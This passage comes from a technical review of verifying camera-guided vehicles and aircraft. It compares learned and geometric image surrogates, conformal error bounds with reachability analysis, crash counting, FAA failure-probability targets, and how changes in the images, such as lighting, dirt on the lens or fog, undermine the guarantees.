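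The team compared surrogates by root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Small world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
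| Taxiing | Large world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

In the taxiing comparison, the world models did better even though the GAN had seen the test images during training. The braking comparison is harder to interpret. Akinwande and colleagues recorded new test images in the CARLA simulator, but the training data for the two GANs are unpublished. If Cai and colleagues used different scenes or camera settings, part of the GANs' error reflects that difference. The colour world model also received the true sun altitude for each test image, while the GANs' latent variables stayed at zero.

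Even the colour world model has a typical pixel error of about 12 per cent of the full brightness range. Images taken at the same distance also differ in ways that the sun's altitude does not explain. For example, the buildings beside the road change when the car moves to another street. The model generates only one image for each combination of distance and sun altitude, so the verification does not cover that variation.

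For the colour result, the team had analysed only three of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and the rest still needed computing time. Based on the greyscale problem, they expect a complete analysis to need about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also replaced the original perception network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one that was easier to verify. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network was more than twice as accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network.

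The greyscale benchmark is now fully resolved, but only for the GAN that stands in for the camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They measured fidelity on simulated images, and the proof does not use those measurements.

### Letting the latent variables change at every step

The sun stays at the same altitude throughout each training run, but the verifier allows it to be on the horizon in one image and overhead in the next, a twentieth of a second later. Such a jump is physically impossible, but allowing it makes the verification more cautious.

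A worst-case proof has to hold for every sequence of latent values, including those in which the sun stays still or moves slowly. A car that is safe under every sequence is therefore safe under the realistic ones. The probabilistic models in the previous section also drew a new error at every step, which could hide danger by making long runs of the same error look very unlikely. A worst-case proof attaches no probabilities to the sequences, so a persistent error counts as much as any other.

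This caution may cause the proof to fail for a safe system. Suppose a controller subtracts 1.5 times its estimate of x from x. With an estimation error v, the next state is −0.5x − 1.5v. If x starts at 0 and v is always 0.4, x moves to −0.6, −0.3 and −0.45, and eventually settles at −0.4, so |x| never exceeds 0.6. If v alternates between 0.4 and −0.4, x moves to −0.6, 0.9 and −1.05, and |x| approaches 1.2. An analysis that lets v vary freely between −0.4 and 0.4 therefore cannot prove that |x| stays below 1, even though it does for every constant error in that range.

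A cell may also be marked unsafe because of an impossible sequence. For braking, this can affect only a few cells, because most of the unsafe cells are unsafe no matter what the system perceives.

Engineers could make the analysis less cautious by treating the latent variable as part of the state and holding it constant from one step to the next. They could then divide the range of sun altitudes into intervals and verify the car separately for each. Ten intervals would require ten times as many starting cells.

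Letting the latent values vary freely cannot make up for images that the surrogate cannot generate. For example, if no latent value produces a shadow across the road, no sequence of them will.

### Surrogates without latent variables

In *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that a GAN's latent variables have no natural limits and that the extra images these variables produce make the reachable sets too large.

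A surrogate like this cannot represent the variation between real images taken in the same state. If half of the runway images show a dash where the other half show a gap, the single image with the smallest average squared error shows a half-bright dash there, which the camera never records.

The controllers in this study turn the image directly into an action, without an intermediate estimate. To find which parts of an image affect this action, Geng and colleagues cover one patch at a time and measure how much the action changes. They then give errors in the influential patches more weight in training. A second term of the training loss penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images.

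The paper reports two sets of results for the largest gap between real and surrogate trajectories, and they conflict on the effect of removing the latent variables. In the Mountain Car task, removing them raises the gap from 0.054 to 0.102 in one set and lowers it to 0.029 in the other. In both sets, penalizing differences in the action reduces the gap in all four tasks. This penalty ties the surrogate to one controller, so changing the controller requires retraining the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues fit their world model only to the images.

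Geng and colleagues go further than the earlier work by bounding the gap between the surrogate and the real system. Both of their methods use conformal prediction on complete runs of the real system.

One method pairs each real run with a surrogate run from the same starting state and records the largest distance between them at any step. Suppose the 95 per cent conformal bound on this distance is Δ. The computed reachable sets always contain the surrogate's run, so enlarging them by Δ ensures that they contain a new real run with probability at least 95 per cent.

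The other method scores each real run by how far it goes outside the computed sets, with a negative score if it stays inside throughout. If the conformal bound is positive, the team enlarges every set by that amount. Otherwise, the sets stay as they are. This method can avoid unnecessary enlargement because the sets may already be large enough to cover part of the gap.

They tested the second method on a car braking in CARLA and on three standard control tasks. The table shows the share of real runs that stayed inside the computed sets, before and after the sets were enlarged, and the average area of the enlarged sets.

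| Task | World model: before | World model: after | World model: area (× 10⁻³) | GAN: before | GAN: after | GAN: area (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole | 44.25% | 94.25% | 2.521 | 5.25% | 93.25% | 1.746 |
| Mountain Car | 48.75% | 95.25% | 0.482 | 0.25% | 97.50% | 1.060 |
| Pendulum | 36.50% | 93.25% | 0.703 | 40.25% | 95.75% | 1.824 |
| Braking | 100% | 100% | 0.145 | 87.25% | 96.25% | 0.202 |

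In three of the four tasks, more than half of the real runs left the world model's sets before enlargement. The reachability analysis was sound, so these departures came from differences between the surrogate and the real images. After enlargement, the share of real runs that stayed inside the sets was close to the 95 per cent target in every case. The world model gave smaller sets than the GAN in three tasks, but larger ones in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole.

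The comparison does not show whether latent variables are harmful in general. The GAN's latent variables came from a standard normal distribution during training, but the analysis limited each one to ±0.05, a range containing only about 4 per cent of that distribution. The analysis therefore left out most of the images the GAN could generate.

A less faithful surrogate can also cause a sound analysis to classify unsafe behaviour as safe. When the analysis used the GAN, only about half of the starting cells it classified as safe in the braking task were safe in simulation, and about two-thirds in Mountain Car. With the deterministic world model, every cell classified as safe was safe in all four tasks.

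(For the braking task, "safe" cannot mean only that the car avoids a collision. The analysis covers ten steps of 0.02 seconds, in which a car travelling at 6.4 metres per second moves less than 1.3 metres, and the obstacle is at least 6 metres away. The classification presumably refers to the goal set that the paper uses as its specification.)

Enlarging the sets can make them too large to be useful. In CartPole, the share of safe cells that could be verified with the world model fell from 85 to 13 per cent. In Pendulum it fell from 93 to 65 per cent, and in Mountain Car and braking it hardly changed. The paper is inconsistent about the higher figures, giving them in one passage as results for the enlarged sets and in a direct comparison as results without enlargement.

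Geng and colleagues attribute the drop in CartPole to small differences that grow over time. A difference that grows by 10 per cent at each step, for example, is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. A conformal bound on the whole run has to allow for this growth, even if the surrogate's images are nearly correct.

The second method does not need a sound reachability analysis. Geng and colleagues also applied it to sets built from a limited number of simulated runs, even though such sets can miss possible states. The world model's enlarged sets contained between 92 and 95 per cent of real runs. The statistical guarantee therefore comes from the real runs, and the surrogate determines how large the sets must be.

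### Deriving images from geometry

For some scenes, engineers can write down the image formula instead of learning it. In the standard pinhole camera model, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears at the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a runway 30 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,000 metres away and 20 pixels wide from 1,500 metres. From any distance in between, it appears between 20 and 30 pixels wide. This bound follows from the formula and requires no sample images.

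Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) use this kind of model in *NNLander-VeriF*, a method for verifying a camera-guided landing system. They express the camera's geometry as a neural network with weights set by hand and join it to the controller, which produces a single network that maps the state to an action, as with the taxiing aircraft. But this image model comes from equations, so gaps in training data can't affect it.

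The work on compositional geometric transformations described earlier applies a similar approach to simple drawn scenes, bounding every pixel as the objects move. Both methods require engineers to know in advance the scene's contents, their shapes and how the camera views them. Geng and colleagues judge that geometric methods work well in structured settings such as runway landing and lane keeping, but poorly in less structured ones. Katz and colleagues likewise note that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric mapping from the state to the image.

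The formula can also be wrong about a familiar scene. A model that draws only the runway's edges and markings leaves out puddles, glare and parked vehicles, and its bounds do not apply to pixels that these change. A learned surrogate can reproduce some of this detail if it appears in the training images. An engineer has to add each effect to a geometric model explicitly, but can read from the equations which effects the proof includes.

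## What the combined safety claim says

A conformal bound on perception error and a sound reachability analysis together support one claim about a real vehicle: the next run will be safe with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed failure probability. The argument has four premises:

1. The equations of motion and the controller in the analysis match those of the real vehicle.
2. Runs in use are exchangeable with the calibration runs.
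3. For such runs, the perception error stays within its bound from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α.
4. The reachability analysis is sound, and the sets it computes contain no unsafe state.

The conclusion follows because a run can leave the computed sets only after some error has exceeded its bound.

A run counts against an α of 5 per cent as soon as one error exceeds the bound. Many such runs end safely, so α is not an estimate of the crash rate. All 30 test landings in Li and colleagues' study met their requirement, although about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract.

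### Who has to defend each premise

The vehicle's engineers have to justify the equations of motion. For the one-tenth-scale racing car, Geng and colleagues use a model in which the tyres never slip. Its constants give a steady speed of 2.4 metres per second and, with the wheels turned fully to 15 degrees, a turning radius of about 1.7 metres. Holding that turn requires a sideways acceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, about a third of gravity. Dry tyres usually have enough grip for this, but a dusty or wet floor might not allow it, and a sliding car can leave the reachable sets even if its perception is perfect. This problem would not show up in the reported coverage of 97.5 per cent, which is the share of runs in which the perception errors stayed within their bounds, whether or not the car stayed within the reachable sets.

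The calibration recordings can help here if they come from the real vehicle. They contain the true state at every step, so engineers can compare it with the state that the equations predict from the previous step. Engineers can then put a conformal bound on the difference, add it to the analysis as a disturbance, and split α between this bound and the one on perception error. In the one-variable loop with perception errors of up to 0.4, a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step raises the long-run limit on |x| from 0.4 to 0.6. Recordings from a simulator that uses the same equations would show no difference between the true and predicted states.

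The operator has to justify assuming that runs in use resemble the calibration runs, because the operator decides where and when the vehicle drives. Strictly speaking, no future run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The operator can best address this by writing down the permitted conditions, drawing the calibration runs at random from them, and forbidding driving in any others.

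Aviation treats physical equipment in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers that equipment should operate in conditions no more severe than those it is qualified for. Unlike heat and vibration, images have no obvious order of severity, and a change that looks harmless to a person can invalidate the guarantee.

To defend the error bound, the test team has to address both the luck of a single calibration set and the risk of choosing among several bounds after seeing the results. Geng and colleagues report twelve region-based versions of each case study, each with its own 95 per cent guarantee. If a team ran all twelve and submitted the one with the smallest reachable sets, the calibration data would have influenced the choice, and the guarantee would no longer strictly apply to that version. With 1,000 calibration runs,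 the loss of coverage is probably no more than about a percentage point. A team can avoid this loss by choosing the version before calibration or by recalibrating the chosen version on new runs.

Reachable sets also tend to spread further than real runs, so the analysis needs error bounds for places that no recorded run visited. Geng and colleagues suggest merging each such place with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. This weakens the probability claim only a little, because a new run is unlikely to go where none of a thousand earlier runs went. However, the proof provides no evidence about how well perception works in those places.

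Finally, the developers of the verification tool have to defend its soundness. Verisig, the tool in both case studies, represents a set of states by a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's error. For angles of up to 0.5 radians, for example, such a tool could replace sin θ by θ plus an error between −0.021 and 0.021. The mathematics is reliable, so the realistic worry is a software bug. Simulation is an easy way to look for one. If a run leaves the computed sets even though the simulated errors stay within the bounds, the computed sets are wrong. Akinwande and colleagues recalculate every crash they find in higher-precision arithmetic, which protects against false alarms but not against false proofs.

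Even a sound analysis covers only the period it models. The racing car's 50 steps last five seconds, enough for one corner of one hallway.

### What the probability ranges over

The probability in Geng and colleagues' theorem is an average over random starts and random perception errors, so the claim does not hold separately for every start, runway or day.

The claim also covers only the chosen starting set. Earlier work had verified the Mountain Car controller with perfect perception for starting positions from −0.59 to −0.45. Geng and colleagues started the range at −0.55 because the controller can be unstable outside the narrower range.

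A 95 per cent claim can be true even if every run from one corner of the starting set fails. Suppose the taxiing aircraft starts anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, with all combinations equally likely. The corner where it is more than 6 metres to the right and points more than 6 degrees further right covers a fifth of the positions and a fifth of the headings, or 4 per cent of the starts. Suppose a worn edge line makes the network estimate that the aircraft is centred when it starts in this corner, and every such run leaves the runway. From all other starts, the errors exceed their bound in 0.5 per cent of runs. The total is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.005, or about 4.5 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent allowance.

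Calibration would not expose the problem either. Of 1,500 calibration runs, about 60 would start in the corner, and about 7 others would have unusually large errors. At α = 0.05, 74 of the 1,500 scores lie above the bound, so all 67 bad runs can be among them without affecting the bound. The reachability analysis includes the corner, but it assumes that errors stay within the bound, which is false there. If one taxiway always brings aircraft onto the runway in that corner, every aircraft from that taxiway will fail.

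Runs recorded on the same day can also fail together. If the light on one day in 25 makes the network fail, all of that day's runs may fail. A team that records 1,500 runs over ten days has sampled only ten days of weather, and has about a two in three chance of never encountering such a day.

Engineers can get a more local claim if they have enough data. They could divide the starting square into 25 equal parts and calibrate each separately, which would take at least 19 runs per part, or 475 in total. The corner's error bound would then be so large that verification would correctly fail there.

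### Four results that sound alike

Each of the main methods can lead to a statement that the vehicle is "verified", but the statements differ in what they assert.

| Result | What it asserts | What the probability covers | What remains to be defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested perception contract | Every run is safe if every estimate lies inside the contract; at least a stated share of test estimates did | Single estimates, with a confidence over test datasets | That no estimate on a real run falls outside, or that the loop recovers when one does |
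| Conformal reachable set | A new run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α | Whole runs, with random starts and errors | That new runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Nested interval-model guarantee | With confidence 1 − α, runs from a given start are safe with probability at least 1 − β | Runs for β, training datasets for α | That the model contains the real system, including the way errors follow one another |
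| Proof about a surrogate | Every run from a given cell is safe for every image the surrogate can generate | Nothing, since the proof contains no probability | That the surrogate can generate the images the camera will record |

The symbol α refers to runs in the conformal result but to training datasets in the interval-model guarantee, which can mislead readers who compare papers. A "95 per cent" result from Peper and colleagues can therefore come with a safety probability of only 0.69.

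The runway corner shows how the four results differ in practice. A contract test that reports each cell separately would probably flag the corner, while a conformal reachable set for the whole square could miss it. Peper and colleagues calculate safety for one starting state at a time, so good starts elsewhere cannot compensate for a bad one. However, their model draws a new environment at every step, so it could miss the danger of a day when conditions stay bad. A surrogate proof allows no rare failures, so it would have to account for the corner if the surrogate had learned to generate the worn edge line.

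### The case for counting crashes

Suppose engineers have 2,000 on-policy runs without a crash. From the crash count alone, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the crash probability is below about 0.15 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 400 taxiing simulations. The conformal claim from the same runs allows a crash probability of up to 5 per cent, more than thirty times as high.

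Counting also needs fewer premises. It uses no equations of motion, error bound or verification tool, and assumes only that test runs resemble runs in use. It takes seconds, whereas the tightest Mountain Car result took 256 hours of computing. On this view, the engineers added assumptions and work but got a weaker number.

The published experiments support the objection. In the waypoint task, counting put the success rate above 99.47 per cent, while Peper and colleagues' model checker gave a range of 58.37 to 100 per cent. The team also uses the counted intervals as the reference for deciding which altered environments really lie outside the model.

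Direct testing can measure more than crashes. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to complete runs of the closed loop, and scores each run by its accumulated violation of the safety specification. Runs of the taxiing aircraft could similarly be scored by how close the aircraft comes to the runway edge. The engineers could then state a minimum distance from the edge that 95 per cent of runs would keep, again without a reachability analysis.

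Part of the gap between 5 and 0.15 per cent comes from the choice of α. If engineers used the largest score in all 2,000 runs as the error bound, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.15 per cent of new runs would exceed it, the same figure that counting gives. This requires a single score for each run, and the reachable sets computed with the larger bound must still avoid the unsafe states. Without further assumptions, the hybrid method can at best match the figure from counting the same runs, so the case for it has to rest on something other than that probability.

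One advantage is that a single error bound supports many safety properties. The distance to the walls, the speed and the heading all follow from the same reachable sets, so engineers can check any number of properties without dividing α among them. If they instead counted failures of ten properties and wanted 95 per cent confidence in all ten results together, the upper limit on each failure rate would rise from 0.15 to about 0.26 per cent. The need for on-policy data does not remove this advantage, because checking another property does not change how the vehicle drives. The advantage is modest, though, because engineers who count failures can reuse the same 2,000 recordings for each new property.

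Engineers can sometimes also measure perception errors without risking a crash, whereas counting failures requires the controller to drive even in the conditions where a crash is most likely. Peper and colleagues place the simulated vehicle in each tile of the state space and record estimates there, so no run has to approach a barrier. Their theorem covers data from complete runs of the closed loop, so strictly speaking it does not apply to measurements collected this way.

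But a conformal bound on whole runs has the same requirement, because its calibration runs must be on-policy. A safety driver who takes over before a collision cuts short the runs most likely to contain large errors. This reply therefore fails for conformal reachable sets, but it holds for perception contracts and interval models, which use errors recorded state by state, and for Dixit and colleagues' score based on the worst viewpoint in each room. These methods need other assumptions instead, such as the interval model's assumption of independence between frames.

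The worst-case treatment of starting states is more valuable. Suppose the steering law overshoots from a thin strip of starting states, covering 0.01 per cent of the starting set, and causes a crash even when perception is accurate. About four times in five, a set of 2,000 random runs would include no start from this strip. A sound analysis covers every starting state, so it cannot miss the crash. This advantage also remains, since it concerns the controller and the vehicle's motion and uses no images.

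It does not extend to failures of perception. Suppose every aircraft started from the runway corner, which held only 4 per cent of the calibration starts. Corner starts would then be 25 times as frequent, and a 5 per cent failure allowance over the whole square would allow every run from the corner to fail. Observing no crashes in 2,000 runs would still limit the corner's failure rate to about 3.7 per cent.

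The hybrid method helps most in explaining the safety margin. A crash count gives the same result for a run that missed the wall by a centimetre and one that stayed in the middle of the hallway. A distance score separates the two, but does not show how the distance depends on perception. In Geng and colleagues' racing study, the reachable sets come closest to the walls just after the corner. Engineers could repeat the analysis with a larger error bound in one region at a time and see where the proof fails first. They would need new runs only if they changed the system.

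Margins can also provide evidence that a count of clean runs leaves out. If the largest error in 2,000 runs is 0.2 and the loop can tolerate 1, a crash would require an error five times as large as any observed. But using this margin to put the probability of a crash below 0.15 per cent requires an assumption about how quickly large errors become rare, and conformal prediction is appealing largely because it needs no such assumption. A team with a finished controller and thousands of clean on-policy runs should report the count and use the reachability analysis mainly to find out what the safety of those runs depends on.

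### Aviation's targets

Both 5 per cent and 0.15 per cent are far too high for a critical system in aviation. The FAA guidance for large passenger aircraft grades failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure is one in ten million for a hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a major one, which might cause injuries or significantly increase the crew's workload.

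The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. They assumed there were at most 100 such failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them.

Suppose a camera guides an aircraft's landings, an average flight lasts two hours, and a perception failure on landing would be catastrophic. An α of 5 per cent per landing corresponds to 2.5 per cent per flight hour, which is 25 million times the target of one in a billion. An α of one in a million would still be 500 times the target.

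At such levels, even the minimum number of calibration runs, 1/α − 1, is very large. If the engineers also want 95 per cent confidence that their particular bound has the stated coverage, they need about three times as many.

| Allowed failure probability per run | Fewest runs for a finite bound | Runs for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 per cent | 19 | 59 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |
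| One in ten million | 9,999,999 | about 30 million |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | about 3 billion |

With separate bounds for seven regions, the minimum for one in a million rises to 6,999,999 runs through each region. At three minutes per landing, even a million landings would take 50,000 hours, or almost six years of continuous landings. A simulator could produce them sooner, but the engineers would then have to argue that it resembles the real runway. Counting crashes requires as many runs as the last column shows, and that number is enough only if none of the runs crashes.

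The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* gives some criteria for landing in poor visibility as rates per landing. These apply to systems guided by radio beams or corrected satellite positioning, not by cameras. For example, malfunctions that affect only low-speed steering should cause the wheels to go off the side of the runway no more than once in ten million landings.

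Under the same guidance, at least 95 per cent of approaches below 500 feet should end in a successful landing, which manufacturers can demonstrate with about 100 approaches. The rest are go-arounds, in which the aircraft climbs away and can try again. By contrast, an undetected malfunction that prevents a safe landing or go-around must be "extremely improbable", the regulator's term for the one-in-a-billion level. A 95 per cent error bound would be much more useful if the vehicle could detect a violation and stop safely, but it usually cannot detect one because measuring the error requires knowing the true state.

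Meeting the number would not be enough for certification either. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a favourable calculation if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Its figures apply only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable". For complex functions that nobody can test exhaustively, manufacturers may use development assurance, a disciplined process of setting requirements and checking the design against them. A network that misreads glare has a design flaw rather than a worn-out part, so the FAA would probably not certify it on a failure rate alone.

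Redundancy could make the testing feasible. If two independent systems each failed once in 30,000 landings, both would fail in the same landing about once in 900 million. A finite conformal bound at one in 30,000 needs only 29,999 runs for each system. However, two cameras facing the same low sun would probably fail together. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks manufacturers to look for common causes of failure.

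## How a change in the images breaks the guarantee

Conformal bounds, tables of error rates and tests of perception contracts all come from recorded data, and they carry over to later runs only if the later images resemble the recorded ones. Statisticians call it a distribution shift when the data met in use follow a different distribution from the test data. For their taxiing model, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of the network's inputs stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent draws from it. They leave relaxing this assumption to future research. Peper and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how the earlier perception abstractions, including contracts, perform when the images change.

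### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance at the same states | Dawn instead of afternoon, or another runway | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Real images instead of simulated ones | A network calibrated in X-Plane guides a real aircraft | The same premise, and often the equations of motion as well |
| A new controller | A retuned steering law takes the aircraft closer to the edge | The same premise, even if the camera and the weather stay the same |
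| Slow change | Dirt builds up on the lens | The same premise, a little more with every run |

A change in the images' appearance doesn't affect the vehicle's motion or the control law, so only the error bound is wrong. A move from simulation to reality is harder to diagnose because the vehicle may also move differently. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the perception gap, the average difference between simulated and real observations of the same state, from the dynamics gap, the difference in how the vehicle moves. Both are distinct from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same controller does its task. A large perception gap may cause only a small performance gap if the differences in the images have little effect on the network's output.

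A bound that covers whole runs must be calibrated on data collected with the controller in use, so a new controller requires a new calibration. A table of error rates for each state can be less affected by a change of controller, but it can still become inaccurate. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that errors can differ from those in the calibration data even within a single region of the state space.

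Slow change is easy to miss because consecutive runs look almost the same. Suppose each run's largest error is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, which puts the 95 per cent bound at about 0.38. Dirt then adds 0.0002 to the error with every run. After 500 runs, the errors range from 0.1 to 0.5, and the bound covers only 70 per cent of runs.

### A constant bias moves the vehicle

In the one-variable loop, where the next state is 0.5x − 0.5v and |v| is at most 0.4, a run that starts between −0.4 and 0.4 stays there. If safety requires |x| to stay below 0.6, this proves the vehicle safe with a margin of 0.2.

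Suppose new lighting makes the network underestimate x by an extra 0.3 in every frame. The next state becomes 0.5x + 0.15 − 0.5w, where w is the old error of up to 0.4. The upper end of the reachable set moves from 0.4 to 0.55 and then to 0.625, which is already unsafe. The set settles at −0.1 to 0.7, which is as wide as before but shifted up by 0.3, the full size of the bias.

Retuning the controller does not help. Subtracting a different fraction of the estimate changes how fast the vehicle drifts, but a constant bias still moves its resting point by the same 0.3, because the controller brings the estimate to zero, not the vehicle's actual position. On the taxiing Cessna, a bias of 1 metre in the position estimate would make the aircraft follow a line 1 metre from the centreline. A heading bias of 5 degrees would be worse. The steering law is φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, and an aircraft rolling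 parallel to the centreline needs φ = 0. With that bias, φ is zero only when the aircraft is 0.44 × 5 / 0.74, or about 3 metres, to one side.

A sound reachability analysis gives no protection here. It takes 0.4 as the error bound and returns the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, which is exactly right for that input. The calculation doesn't use any images, so the result is the same at noon, at dawn and with mud on the lens. A more precise tool won't help and, if anything, leaves less slack. A loose analysis that had returned −0.8 to 0.8 would still have contained the biased runs, by luck. A proof about a perception surrogate has the same weakness, since it covers fog only if the surrogate can generate fog.

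Peper and colleagues measured the effect of a bias in their waypoint task, where the agent has to come within 2 units of its goal. They added a constant offset to the estimated position of the waypoint and ran 1,000 trials at each setting:

| Offset | Success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% |
| 2.80 | 9.2% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% |

The model checker had calculated a success probability of at least 58.37 per cent, but this bound did not hold at an offset of 2.45. The agent presumably settled just outside the 2-unit radius and succeeded only when noise pushed it inside. The results leave out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because the team could not tell conclusively whether the success rate had left the verified range. That range was wide enough that performance could get a good deal worse and still fall within it. The offset was added directly to the estimates, so the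 experiment tests the control loop and not a camera.

### How feedback enlarges a small shift

Geng and colleagues stress that perception error varies with the vehicle's state, so a real bias is rarely constant. Networks usually do worst in states that seldom appear in their training data. If a shift in the images pushes the vehicle towards such states, the next errors are larger and push it further.

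Suppose the network underestimates x by 0.75x whenever x is positive. In the original lighting there is no other error, so the loop steers x to zero and the problem hardly shows in the calibration runs. New lighting then adds a constant underestimate of 0.05. The next state becomes 0.875x + 0.025, and x settles at 0.2, four times the added error. In general, if the underestimate grows by s for each unit of x, adding a constant underestimate of b moves the resting point by b/(1 − s).

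Doubling a small change in the images can also turn a modest offset into a loss of control. Suppose the calibration data thin out beyond x = 0.3, and from there the error grows by 1.2 for each unit of x instead of 0.75. With a shift of 0.05, x still ends at 0.2. With a shift of 0.1, x would have ended at 0.4 at the lower rate, but it passes 0.3 after eleven steps and then moves away from zero faster and faster.

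*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) derives a related result for errors in a model of the vehicle's motion. Its limit on lost coverage depends on how close the nearest calibration points are to the planned state and how densely they lie around it. The proof assumes that the error distribution changes gradually from place to place. This is often reasonable for motion, but images can change abruptly, for example where a runway marking stops.

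### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

If the error stays within its bound for the whole run with probability 0.95 under the calibration conditions, it does so with probability at least 0.95 − d under the new conditions, where d is the distance between the old and new distributions of whole runs. This holds for every calibration set, so it also holds for the average over calibration sets, which is what ordinary conformal prediction controls. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also measures the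 shift between whole trajectories, and in its notation a probability β falls to no less than max(0, β − ε).

No tighter limit than this is possible without further information. In the dirty-lens example, the distance between the old and new distributions of the largest error is 0.25, and coverage fell by exactly 25 points.

A limit based on counting crashes is just as vulnerable to a shift, because "the vehicle does not crash" is also an event. If 2,000 runs without a crash put the crash rate below 0.15 per cent, a shift of distance 0.1 raises that limit to 10.15 per cent.

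Average coverage can hide complete failure in some conditions. Suppose the engineers calibrated in clear weather, where coverage is exactly 95 per cent, and then one run in ten meets fog, where the bound always fails. Coverage over all runs is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5 per cent. The distance from the calibration runs is 0.1, so the formula guarantees 85 per cent, which is close to the true figure. For the runs in fog alone, the distance is 1, the formula guarantees nothing, and the true coverage is zero. The 85.5 per cent average is therefore no help to an operator who can see from the tower that there is fog.

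If one in ten calibration runs had also been foggy, a bound with 95 per cent coverage would have needed to hold in at least half of the foggy runs, because at most 5 per cent of all runs may exceed it. The bound would therefore have been wider, and the safety proof might have failed, which would have been the correct result.

### Why the distance is hard to estimate

The Cessna's pictures have only 128 pixels and 256 shades of grey, but that still allows about 10³⁰⁸ different images. Two batches of a thousand pictures from the same runway on the same afternoon would probably have no picture in common, so directly comparing how often each picture appears would give a distance of 1. A better estimate needs the probability density of the images, which, like the formula for the camera, is unavailable. Correia and Louizos say that estimating the distance without densities is impractical.

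Engineers could instead train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it flags 70 per cent of new images and 10 per cent of old ones in a large held-out test, the distance between the image distributions is at least about 0.6. But the safety argument depends on an upper limit on that distance, and a poor classifier may miss a difference that exists.

The true distance can also be too large to be useful. Suppose a camera pixel that always recorded some light fails and stays black. No new image can then match an old one, so the distance is 1 and the formula guarantees no coverage, even though the network may return the same estimates as before.

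Measuring the distance between error scores, with one score per run, avoids both difficulties. This distance is never larger than the distance between the runs themselves, and it ignores changes that don't affect the errors. But computing the scores requires knowing the true state throughout runs in the new conditions, and engineers who have that data can measure the new coverage directly.

Small differences between the old and new image distributions add up over a run. Suppose that, after the same history, the old and new distributions of the next image are never more than ε apart. Then an old run and a new run can be paired so that they receive the same image as often as possible. As long as they have matched so far, they receive different images at the next frame with probability at most ε, so they stay identical for T frames with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The distance between the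 distributions of whole runs is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.001 and the 90 steps of Mountain Car, this limit is 0.086, so 95 per cent coverage falls to no less than 86.4 per cent. For a minute of driving at 20 frames a second, with the same ε, the limit is 0.70 and the guaranteed coverage is 25 per cent. The calculation already allows for feedback, because it places no limit on how much the runs can differ after their first different image.

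Comparing frames without their history can miss changes in the runs. If fog used to affect a random tenth of the frames in every run and now affects every frame in a tenth of the runs, the overall mix of frames is unchanged, but the runs are very different.

### Taxiing at other times of day

The study of Boeing's TaxiNet by Fremont and colleagues is from 2020 and tested a prototype, but it is still one of the clearest measurements of what happens when the same states look different to the camera. Boeing did not at first tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they did not know which conditions the training images lacked. They drew the time of day at random between 6 am and 6 pm, chose among six kinds of cloud, sometimes added rain, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline. A run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds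 and stayed there until the simulation ended at 30 seconds.

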